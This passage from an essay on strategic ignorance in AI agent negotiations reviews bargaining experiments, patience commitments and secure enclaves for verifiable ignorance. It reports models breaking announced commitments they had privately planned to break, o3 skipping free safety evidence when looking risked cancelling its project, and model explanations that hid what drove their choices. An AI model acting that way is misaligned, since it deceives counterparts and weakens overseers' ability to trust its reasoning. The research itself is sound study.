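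This tactic is safer when the agent knows the other side's exact values. If it knows only that the box maker prefers bays to pallets, it can't tell whether the box maker would accept the second offer. That offer would leave the box maker worse off than no deal if it valued a bay at 1.5. An agent that knows the true value is 4 can see that the box maker still gains.

In markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to make extractive counteroffers, GPT-6 Sol agents made an average of 0.63 per negotiation with partial information and 1.50 with exact values. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum, while the first agent's fell by 22.5%. But extractive counteroffers don't always reduce the joint gain. GPT-6 Luna agents also made more of them with exact values, but their joint gain rose because they found better trades.

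With ten kinds of goods instead of two, there was more to discover, and exact values raised joint gains for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged. Another way to get the benefit of exact values without the haggling is to give them to a mediator, which proposes a deal that both agents can accept or reject. In a test, this achieved close to the maximum gain.

Knowing each other's exact values led sellers in the auction to ask for more and, for nine of the ten models, buyers to offer less. Suppose a box is worth 90 to a buyer and costs a seller 30. If the seller asks 80 because it knows the buyer's value, and the buyer bids 40 because it knows the seller's cost, they miss a trade that would have gained them 60 in total. All the traders might therefore prefer a rule that hid exact values. The experiment doesn't show that any single trader would gain by choosing not to look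 when the others did, because the researchers changed what all the traders knew at once.

### Who makes the last offer

Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining game helps explain why knowledge hurt agents in one study and enabled exploitation in another. A buyer and a seller took turns, and the final message could only accept or reject, so the agent that started always had the chance to make the last offer. The researchers scored each agreement as four times the product of the two sides' shares of the surplus. An even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36, and no deal scores 0.

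With six messages, exact knowledge of both sides' limits improved the average score for seven of the ten models. For Grok 4.7, it raised the share of negotiations that ended in agreement from 80 to 100 percent, but the average score of those agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17. As a seller, Grok 4.7 took 98.7 percent of the surplus when it started the negotiation and 17.4 percent when it responded.

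GPT-5.1 also learned to wait for the last offer. With exact information, its negotiations reached that offer 57 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent with partial information. In about three quarters of those cases, the agent then demanded a larger share than it had before. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents could never make the last offer alone, because both sides named a price in every round.

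The order of offers can outweigh an information advantage. When Erdogan and colleagues gave only one agent the exact values, that agent could still get less than its uninformed counterpart if it moved second. A supplier worried about what a purchasing agent knows might therefore benefit from asking who makes the final offer.

### Patience as a commitment

An owner can also affect how the surplus is divided by instructing its agent to be patient. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models. In each negotiation, a buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low.

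Each agent's prompt included a number for its own patience and one for the other agent's. An agent with patience of 0.9 counts each round of delay as a 10 percent loss of profit, and one with patience of 0.4 counts it as a 60 percent loss. When the buyer had 0.9 and the seller 0.4, the buyer got 71 percent of the surplus on average. With the numbers reversed, the buyer got 40 percent. Ideal players would have divided the surplus much less evenly, with the buyer getting about 91 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second.

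The experiment's main factors together explained only about 15 percent of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained variation, or about 14 percent of the total. It was still the most important factor in the main experiment, well ahead of the models' general capability.

The instruction works somewhat like Schelling's bet with a third party, because the owner gives the agent a reason to hold out and the counterpart knows about it. In the laboratory, the counterpart has no reason to doubt the number, because the experimenters put it in both prompts. A real box maker can't see the purchasing agent's prompt, and the food company could rewrite it at any time. Liang and Xu didn't test what happens when an agent's patience is hidden. They also changed the agent's instruction and the counterpart's knowledge of it together, so the results can't show how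 much of the gain came from the counterpart giving way to a visible commitment.

Liang and Xu tested whether owners gain by exaggerating their patience, as they might if patience worked purely as a commitment. They varied the patience stated in the agent's prompt, calculated the owner's payoff using its true patience, and kept the counterpart's patience at 0.9. For sellers whose true patience was 0.7, telling the agent to act as though it were 0.9 was best on average with seven of the nine models. For sellers whose true patience was 0.9, honest instructions were best with all nine. With five of the models, buyers did better when their agent was less patient than they were. Less patient buyers tended to settle sooner, which may have made up for worse terms.

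An agent that cannot show its instructions can only announce what it intends to do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such announcements are reliable. Groups of five agents played six kinds of game for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action and then acted.

GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 97 percent of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but only 15 percent of the time in a game where the group's reward depended on its least hardworking member. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its announcements in the second game but broke 62 percent of them in another. Where agents broke their word most often, they had usually written in their private plans that they would. Agents sometimes kept their word more often when a game was repeated. In the restaurant game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round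 and only 6 percent in the second.

Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding, and the resulting differences in payoff lasted for all ten rounds. Similarly, if a purchasing agent promised not to open a credit file, one supplier's agent might believe it completely and another might ignore it, whether or not the promise was true.

### When models choose whether to look

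In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had four models decide whether to launch a system, such as one for detecting fraud. Before deciding, they could inspect evidence about the system's safety. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and stopping earned 0. Each model faced 900 versions of the decision five times.

When the evidence was available directly, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72 percent, GPT-5.5 68 percent and o3 48 percent. When the models skipped it, the reason was mostly the penalty for looking. In a follow-up with 50 scenarios, all four always looked when looking carried no penalty and created no obligations. When the penalty was 60 points, Opus looked 72 percent of the time and the others between 18 and 33 percent.

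The models judged the value of the evidence poorly. If an undetected problem always causes a failure, a free inspection is worth 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10 percent and 105 points when it is 70 percent. Yet raising the chance from 10 to 70 percent increased inspection rates by at most 21 percentage points.

In one case, a model did seem to avoid knowledge itself. When looking was free but might lead to the project's delay or cancellation, o3 looked only 40 percent of the time. It looked 86 percent of the time when it would have to fix any problem but the project couldn't be cancelled. It seems to have been protecting its payoff more than avoiding responsibility. A second model classified the reasons the models gave for not looking and labelled none of them strategic ignorance. That is weak evidence about their motives, because Tafveez found that the models' explanations often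 left out what had changed their decisions.

In this experiment, no observer had a stake in whether the models looked at the free information, so always looking was correct by Blackwell's theorem. Always looking would be a mistake in the envelope game, and the results can't show whether the models would stop doing it there.

*Trust Between AI Agents* comes closer, because its agents deal with the same partners repeatedly and pay to check their work. It measures trust by comparing how often a model checked a reliable partner with and without memory of earlier games, which separates trust from the model's general caution. But the partner was scripted to succeed or fail on a fixed schedule, so it couldn't reward an agent for not checking or leave one that did.

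In other repeated games, the researchers decide what the agents see. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) had five models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma without telling them whether their opponent had instructions to be cooperative or selfish. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with older models. In both studies, an agent could learn its opponent's type only from how the opponent played. *CoopEval* (2026) gave agents a record of earlier rounds, and each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another.

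*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* let agents read the program their opponent had submitted in the previous round before writing their own. Agents using Kimi K2 played ten rounds in each of ten runs. Those told to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents, perhaps because the opponents could read their code. In a separate test, the best models correctly predicted 88 percent of the time whether a program would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner. They did worse on programs that made random choices. Models can therefore already learn usefully about a counterpart by reading its code, but the study didn't test whether an agent could gain by visibly declining to read it.

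The table sorts these experiments by who decided what the agent would learn and how often the agents met.

| Who decided | One meeting | Repeated meetings |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers | Miceli-Barone and colleagues; Erdogan and colleagues; *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*; Liang and Xu | *CoopEval*; *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*; Proverbio and colleagues; *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* |
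| The agent, with nobody who could respond to its choice | Tafveez | *Trust Between AI Agents* |
| The agent, with a counterpart that could see its choice and respond | No known experiment | No known experiment |

Nobody appears to have published a version of the envelope game with language models, or any other experiment in which a model can visibly decline to learn its counterpart's type. The case for avoidance by AI agents therefore rests on theory and on experiments with people.

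### An experiment that would fill the gap

The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. A purchasing agent and a selling agent could play the repeated box trade from the worked example, with prompts like those in *CoopEval*. Each round, the purchasing agent would decide whether to look at a hidden fact, then whether to cooperate. The selling agent would then decide whether to continue. The researchers would vary what was hidden, how long the relationship was likely to last, and whether the selling agent could see if the purchasing agent had looked. The theory predicts a different result for each version.

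| Hidden fact | Chance of another round | Supplier sees a look? | What the purchasing agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New temptation each round | 80% | Yes | Not look, which earns it 5 |
| New temptation each round | 80% | No | Look, which earns it 7.8 while the supplier trusts it |
| New temptation each round | 95% | Yes | Either, because the relationship is worth 20 and the largest temptation is 10 |
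| Supplier's lasting type, with 20% of suppliers weak | 80% | Yes | Look, which earns it 6 instead of 5 |

A model that refuses to look in every version would have a general preference for avoiding information, and one that always looks would have the opposite bias. Only a model that looks in the second and fourth versions but not in the first would behave as the theory predicts. With about 125 relationships in each version, the researchers would have a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference between looking 50 percent and 70 percent of the time.

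The experiments would also need to track what the supplier does. If the purchasing agent looks and then cooperates, the theory predicts that the supplier will leave in the first version and stay in the third. A strong supplier should also stay in the fourth. If a model playing the supplier never leaves, the purchasing agent has no reason to stop looking, so some runs should use a scripted supplier that follows the theory. Other runs should hide the fact from the purchasing agent without giving it a choice, and tell the supplier that the agent had none. Comparing these runs with the first version would show whether suppliers respond differently when the agent chose not to know.

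The agents should play many relationships and remember how earlier ones turned out, because the participants in Copenhagen needed several rounds to learn to refuse. The prompts should also avoid the wording of published games, which a model may have seen in training.

A simpler test would add one step to Miceli-Barone and colleagues' negotiations. Before bargaining, each agent would choose whether to see the other's reservation price. In half the negotiations, each agent would also learn what the other chose. Untrained agents should eventually decline to look in both cases, because they bargain worse when they know the other's price. An agent trained to use the information well would have no reason to decline in secret, so if it declined only when its counterpart would find out, it would be using ignorance strategically.

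## Verifiable ignorance and evidence from agent marketplaces

In an experiment, the researchers can tell the supplier whether the purchasing agent looked. A real supplier needs some other evidence, because it has no reason to trust an agent that can look in secret. That evidence can be imperfect, since in the worked example a supplier could deter the agent from looking by detecting about one look in three.

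### Showing that an agent hasn't looked

The credit bureau's notices amount to a third-party log of queries, which the box maker can check for the food company's name. But the log covers only one source. The food company could ask a sister company to pull the file, buy similar data from a broker or reread a copy it saved last year. A log that the buyer keeps is much weaker evidence, because the buyer can leave a query out.

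A marketplace could instead restrict what the purchasing agent receives, perhaps to the product, the quantity, the delivery date and a price limit. If the marketplace runs the agent, the box maker can check the published list of the agent's inputs. But the price limit can still reflect the credit file. An employee who has read the file can cut the limit from $1.20 a box to $1.00, and the agent will then press a desperate supplier for a lower price even though it never received the file. The box maker would be safer if the company had to set the limit before opening the file.

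Sometimes a company has a good reason to read the file, such as deciding whether to pay in advance. It could run two instances of its agent, one to read the file and one to negotiate. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, suggest that such instances could check each other's reasoning for leaks. The box maker could ask to see the messages between them. But even a one-word message can reveal something. If the instance with the file refuses to pay in advance, the negotiating instance can guess why. The delay before an answer could also reveal something, and it wouldn't appear in the messages' text.

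Secure hardware offers stronger evidence. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer that runs a program so that the machine's owner can't read or change it. Through *remote attestation*, the hardware signs a statement that identifies the code in the enclave. The box maker can check that this is the code it inspected, and so confirm that the program never contacts the credit bureau. Schlegel and Sun cite a test on NVIDIA's Hopper chips in which this protection reduced performance by less than 7 percent.

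Attestation works better for proving that an agent lacks information than for proving that it will keep most other promises. Nobody can tell from a neural network's parameters how it will treat a supplier once it has data showing that the supplier is desperate, but checking whether a program ever passes the credit file to the network is much easier.

Enclaves do leak, however. Attackers have learned secrets from them by timing memory operations, exploiting instructions that a chip runs before it knows whether they are needed, and watching which parts of memory a program uses. If the food company owns the machine, it has many opportunities to try these attacks.

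The food company could also run a second agent outside the enclave, which pulls the file and passes on its conclusions as a new price limit. Locking up the login details would make this harder. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an AI agent with provably exclusive control of its own X account, because secure hardware holds the credentials. If the company's only login to the credit bureau were inside the attested program, nobody at the company could use it for anything else. They could still open a second account unless the bureau checked who was applying. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar weakness in reputation systems, which fail if an agent can return under a new identity.

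Proving that an agent has forgotten something is harder than proving that it never looked, because a single surviving copy makes the proof worthless. The evidence is convincing only if the information first arrives inside the enclave and the attested code can't send it out before deleting it. For example, a company that downloaded the credit file to an ordinary server last year can't prove that it has no copy today.

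### How an option to forget changes a game

Schlegel and Sun represent credible forgetting as a pill that a player can take before any of its moves. The other players see it take the pill, and the pill does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Afterwards, the player remembers taking the pill but can no longer distinguish between certain past events. It can also take the pill in advance to forget something it is about to learn.

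In the main example, a spy offers to sell the KGB a list of names. The KGB won't pay for a list it hasn't checked, but once it has read the names, it has no reason to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. The pill makes the following sale possible.

1. The KGB pays through an intermediary and holds the spy in custody.
2. It reads the list and checks it.
3. If it is satisfied, the spy keeps the money and leaves.
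4. If it isn't, it takes the pill and forgets the names. The spy then returns the money, and the KGB lets the spy go.

Suppose the list is worth 100 to the KGB and the price is 60. Without the pill, the KGB could pretend to be dissatisfied, recover its money and keep the names, for a gain of 100 instead of 40. With the pill, a false complaint earns it nothing, so it complains only if the list is worth less than the price. The KGB can also make the spy take the pill, so that the spy can't sell the same list again.

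*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated marketplace built on the same principle. Buyers' agents could read information before deciding whether to pay for it, and forgot whatever they didn't buy. Being able to inspect the information first led to better results.

Forgetting can also work as a commitment in bargaining. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $12,000 for a carpet that the vendor values at $2,000. The vendor asks for $10,000 and the buyer offers $4,000. Each believes there is a probability π that the other is stubborn and will never move. In the usual equilibrium, flexible traders imitate stubborn ones for a while and give in at a random time. The probability that a trader has given in by time t is

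F(t) = 1 − e^(−βt/3),

where β is the rate at which delay reduces the value of a deal. By time −3 ln(π)/β, only stubborn traders are still holding out. The waiting is very wasteful. A flexible trader can expect to gain only $2,000, the same as by giving in immediately, although a sale creates $10,000 of value.

Now suppose the vendor sees the buyer take a pill that makes it forget how long they have been haggling. The vendor can no longer build a reputation for stubbornness, because the buyer won't remember it. In the equilibrium that Schlegel and Sun construct, the buyer always offers $4,000 and a flexible vendor accepts. The buyer gains $8,000 and the vendor $2,000.

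This equilibrium looks fragile. Like the unreachable driver in Chicken, the forgetful buyer benefits only if the vendor expects it to hold out. But a buyer that can still reason might work out that a flexible vendor would have accepted already, conclude that this one is stubborn and pay the $10,000. If the vendor also took a pill and both held out, there would be no sale.

A party that forgets may also gain at its counterpart's expense. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a shop offers the same customer one item on each of two days. The item is worth the same to the customer on both days, and that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A shop with a memory charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second, it charges 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 otherwise. Customers foresee this, so only those with a value of at least 0.6 buy on the first day, and the shop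 earns

0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45

on average. A shop that visibly forgets its customers charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5. But the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, so customers would have reason to object if this shop deleted its records.

Forgetting sometimes protects people only if everyone does it. Schlegel and Sun imagine a mafia that kills any business owner who offers too little protection money, to frighten the next one. An owner who forgets the earlier murders is still in danger, because the mafia wants to frighten the others. If all the owners forget and the mafia knows it, it gains nothing by killing. A marketplace could do the same by erasing every trader's history, though this would also erase the reputations of honest traders.

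### Disclosure that disappears if there is no deal

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed proposal for using enclaves in negotiation. Its title combines "NDA", for non-disclosure agreement, with "AI". An inventor wants an investor's money but fears that the investor will steal the idea. Each sends an AI agent into an enclave. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives its agent the invention. The inventor's agent reveals the whole invention to the investor's agent, and the two bargain. If both accept a deal, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either declines, the enclave deletes the whole session.

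Suppose the invention is worth $1 million with the investor's help, and the inventor working alone could earn a fraction α of that. If the agents divide the extra value equally, the inventor's share is (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.4, the inventor gets $700,000 and the investor $300,000. Without the enclave, the inventor would reveal nothing and earn $400,000.

The box maker could use the same arrangement to reveal its cash shortage, so the agents could consider exchanging early payment for a discount. If the talks failed, the food company would learn only that they had failed, but in a weekly trade even that may reveal too much. If the food company gives its agent a budget of $1.10 and gets no deal, it can infer that the box maker wanted more. By changing the budget every Monday, it could find the box maker's reservation price within a few weeks, even though the enclave deleted every session.

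The hardware also has to be worth less to break than to protect. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting a secret among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. Let ω be the secret's value, p the chance of detecting each provider's breach and C the penalty. Collusion doesn't pay if

(1 − p)^k × ω/k ≤ [1 − (1 − p)^k] × C.

(The inequality printed in the paper has a different probability in it and, unlike this one, doesn't lead to the paper's final formula.) With p at one half and a penalty of $1 million, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $1 million. Requiring three providers to collude raises the limit to $21 million. If the secret is worth more than that, the inventor should reveal only part of the idea.

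A simpler alternative is to prove one fact and reveal nothing else. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of certifying that a company has sufficient funds without showing its balance. Stephenson and colleagues object that buyers may not know which facts to ask about. If a seller proves that a product lifts 10,000 pounds and uses little gasoline, the buyer could assume it is a forklift when it is actually an elephant. This is a serious problem for inventions, but a food company that only wants to know whether the box maker can finish Monday's order has a much narrower question, which a certificate might answer.

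An enclave also achieves little if the agents don't respond sensibly to evidence that they are in one. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten language models to act as an inventor's agent and reply to an investor's agent. Another model scored how much each reply revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The table shows the average scores from 2,000 runs.

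| What the inventor's agent learned about security | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The prompt said there was no enclave | 0.30 |
| The prompt said there was an enclave | 0.45 |
| The prompt said so, and an attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| The prompt said so, but an attestation check failed | 0.09 |

An unsupported claim raised disclosure by almost half. A successful check added hardly anything on average, but its effect varied widely between models. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64 and lowered GPT-4o's by 0.53. Bottazzi and Park ran no real enclave and simulated the check results, so they measured only how the agents reacted. A box maker whose agent believes unsupported claims would do better to have ordinary software check the attestation and release the secret only if the attestation passes.

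### When players refuse a platform's information

Erdogan and colleagues treated what each agent knows as set by the marketplace, but an agent may refuse to read what the marketplace sends. Taneva and Wiseman (2025), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, study games in which players can publicly and irrevocably refuse information.

In their example, a government agency needs an internet supplier. It requires one of two equally likely technical solutions, E or F, but lacks the expertise to tell which. It can publish a report on its operations that would let the bidders work this out. Before bidding, a small firm can invest in E, in F, or in neither. A large firm bids high or low. These are the payoffs when the agency needs E, with the small firm's first.

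| Small firm's choice | Large firm bids high | Large firm bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in E | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Don't invest | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Invest in F | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

If the agency needs F, the two investment rows swap. The agency gets 1 if the small firm invests in the right solution and the large firm bids low, and 0 otherwise.

If both firms read the report, the small firm does best to invest in the right solution whatever the large firm bids (it gets 3 rather than 2 if the bid is high, and 1 rather than 0 if the bid is low). The large firm expects this and bids low, so the small firm and the agency each get 1.

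Suppose the small firm shows that it hasn't read the report, perhaps by bidding before the agency publishes it. Investing blindly would earn the small firm 1.5 on average against a high bid and −0.5 against a low one. Not investing would earn it 2 and 0 respectively, so it doesn't invest. The large firm then bids high, and both firms get 2 while the agency gets 0.

The refusal has to be irrevocable. If the small firm could still read the report in secret, it would earn 3 against the high bid. The large firm would foresee this and bid low.

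The agency can recover some of its loss by making the report less reliable. Suppose it commits to a lottery. With probability 0.4, it gives the small firm the real report and privately advises the large firm to bid low. With probability 0.4, it gives the small firm the real report but advises a high bid. With probability 0.2, it gives the small firm a blank report and advises a high bid. A large firm that receives the advice to bid high expects 2/3 from either bid, so it has no reason to disobey. By accepting whatever the agency sends, the small firm earns

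0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2,

which is just as much as it gets by refusing. If both firms go along with the scheme, the agency gets what it wants 40 percent of the time instead of never.

Refusal can also protect players from a platform that misleads them. In a 2023 version of the paper, Taneva and Wiseman describe two firms that each choose between two projects, only one of which can succeed. A firm earns 2 if both choose the right project, 1 if it alone does, and 0 otherwise. The platform wants them to fail, so two thirds of the time it recommends the wrong project to both. If both follow the advice, each earns 2/3 on average. If one firm publicly refuses the advice and picks at random, the other does best by doing the opposite of what the platform recommends. The firm that refused then earns ½ × (2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1), or 5/6, on average. To keep both firms reading its advice, the platform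 has to reduce how often it recommends the wrong project to about 61 percent of the time.

Taneva and Wiseman also give an example in which the option to refuse hurts both players. Each does better by refusing to read, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had been obliged to read.

### What agents knew in real and simulated markets

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a marketplace in which Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Each agent knew what its owner had told it in an interview of less than ten minutes. It could learn about the other employees only from what their agents posted on the company's Slack. Some agents disclosed a lot, including one looking for a bike that announced it had up to $100 to spend.

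The agents made more than five deals each on average over the week, so some may have dealt with the same partner twice, but Anthropic doesn't report whether earlier deals affected later ones. Their owners were colleagues, and one asked for gentle bargaining to avoid seeming like a haggler. The agents had no private file about the other side that they could have opened or refused to open.

Anthropic also ran a hidden comparison, in which agents using Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than agents using the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Yet owners rated the deals as equally fair. The participants in Copenhagen learned to refuse information because they saw how many points they earned in each round. A company that can't tell a poor deal from a good one would take much longer to learn when to refuse it.

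*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft simulation of the same name, in which agents place orders for invented customers with invented restaurants and contractors. The customers' agents don't initially know who can fill an order or at what price, and the businesses' agents don't know the customers' budgets or preferences. Each customer has a single request, so neither side has a future relationship to protect.

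Most of the models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Of the three cases, this comes closest to declining information, but it doesn't look strategic. A business couldn't see which rivals a customer's agent had contacted, so it couldn't reward the agent for contacting fewer. Customers' total gains also fell when a search returned 100 results instead of three, by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. A platform could have helped these 2025 models by showing them fewer results, but only because they chose poorly.

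Walmart's software negotiates real contracts within continuing relationships, although its counterparts are human suppliers rather than AI agents. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), a three-month pilot in Canada reached agreement with 64 percent of 89 suppliers and saved an average of 1.5 percent. After Walmart extended the system to other countries, those figures rose to 68 percent and 3 percent. Walmart chose suppliers for which it had accurate data on payment terms, and its buyers specified in advance which concessions the software could trade, such as offering 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before ending a contract in return for better payment terms. Walmart therefore began with records about each supplier, while the suppliers learned Walmart's terms through the software's offers.

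Other companies' systems are also designed to learn about the other side. Revilla and Saenz (2025) say in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that fully autonomous systems use supplier history and market data. At the shipping company Maersk, where a person approves the final agreement, the AI got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. Suppliers that notice this have the same reason as the firms in Laffont and Tirole's model to hide their strengths. Revilla and Saenz don't report whether any suppliers did so.

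None of these accounts mentions an agent turning down information to reassure its counterpart. That is weak evidence that it never happens, because a query an agent didn't make usually leaves no record, and companies have little reason to publish what their negotiators know. Walmart's 3 percent savings could come from using what it knew about suppliers, or from negotiating contracts nobody had time for before. Without a comparison group, the savings figures also can't show whether suppliers would have offered more to a buyer that knew less.

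A marketplace could find out by giving real traders' agents the test proposed for language models and tracking both sides' later orders. In the box trade, the credit bureau would also need to record the Mondays when a buyer with access to the file ordered without opening it.
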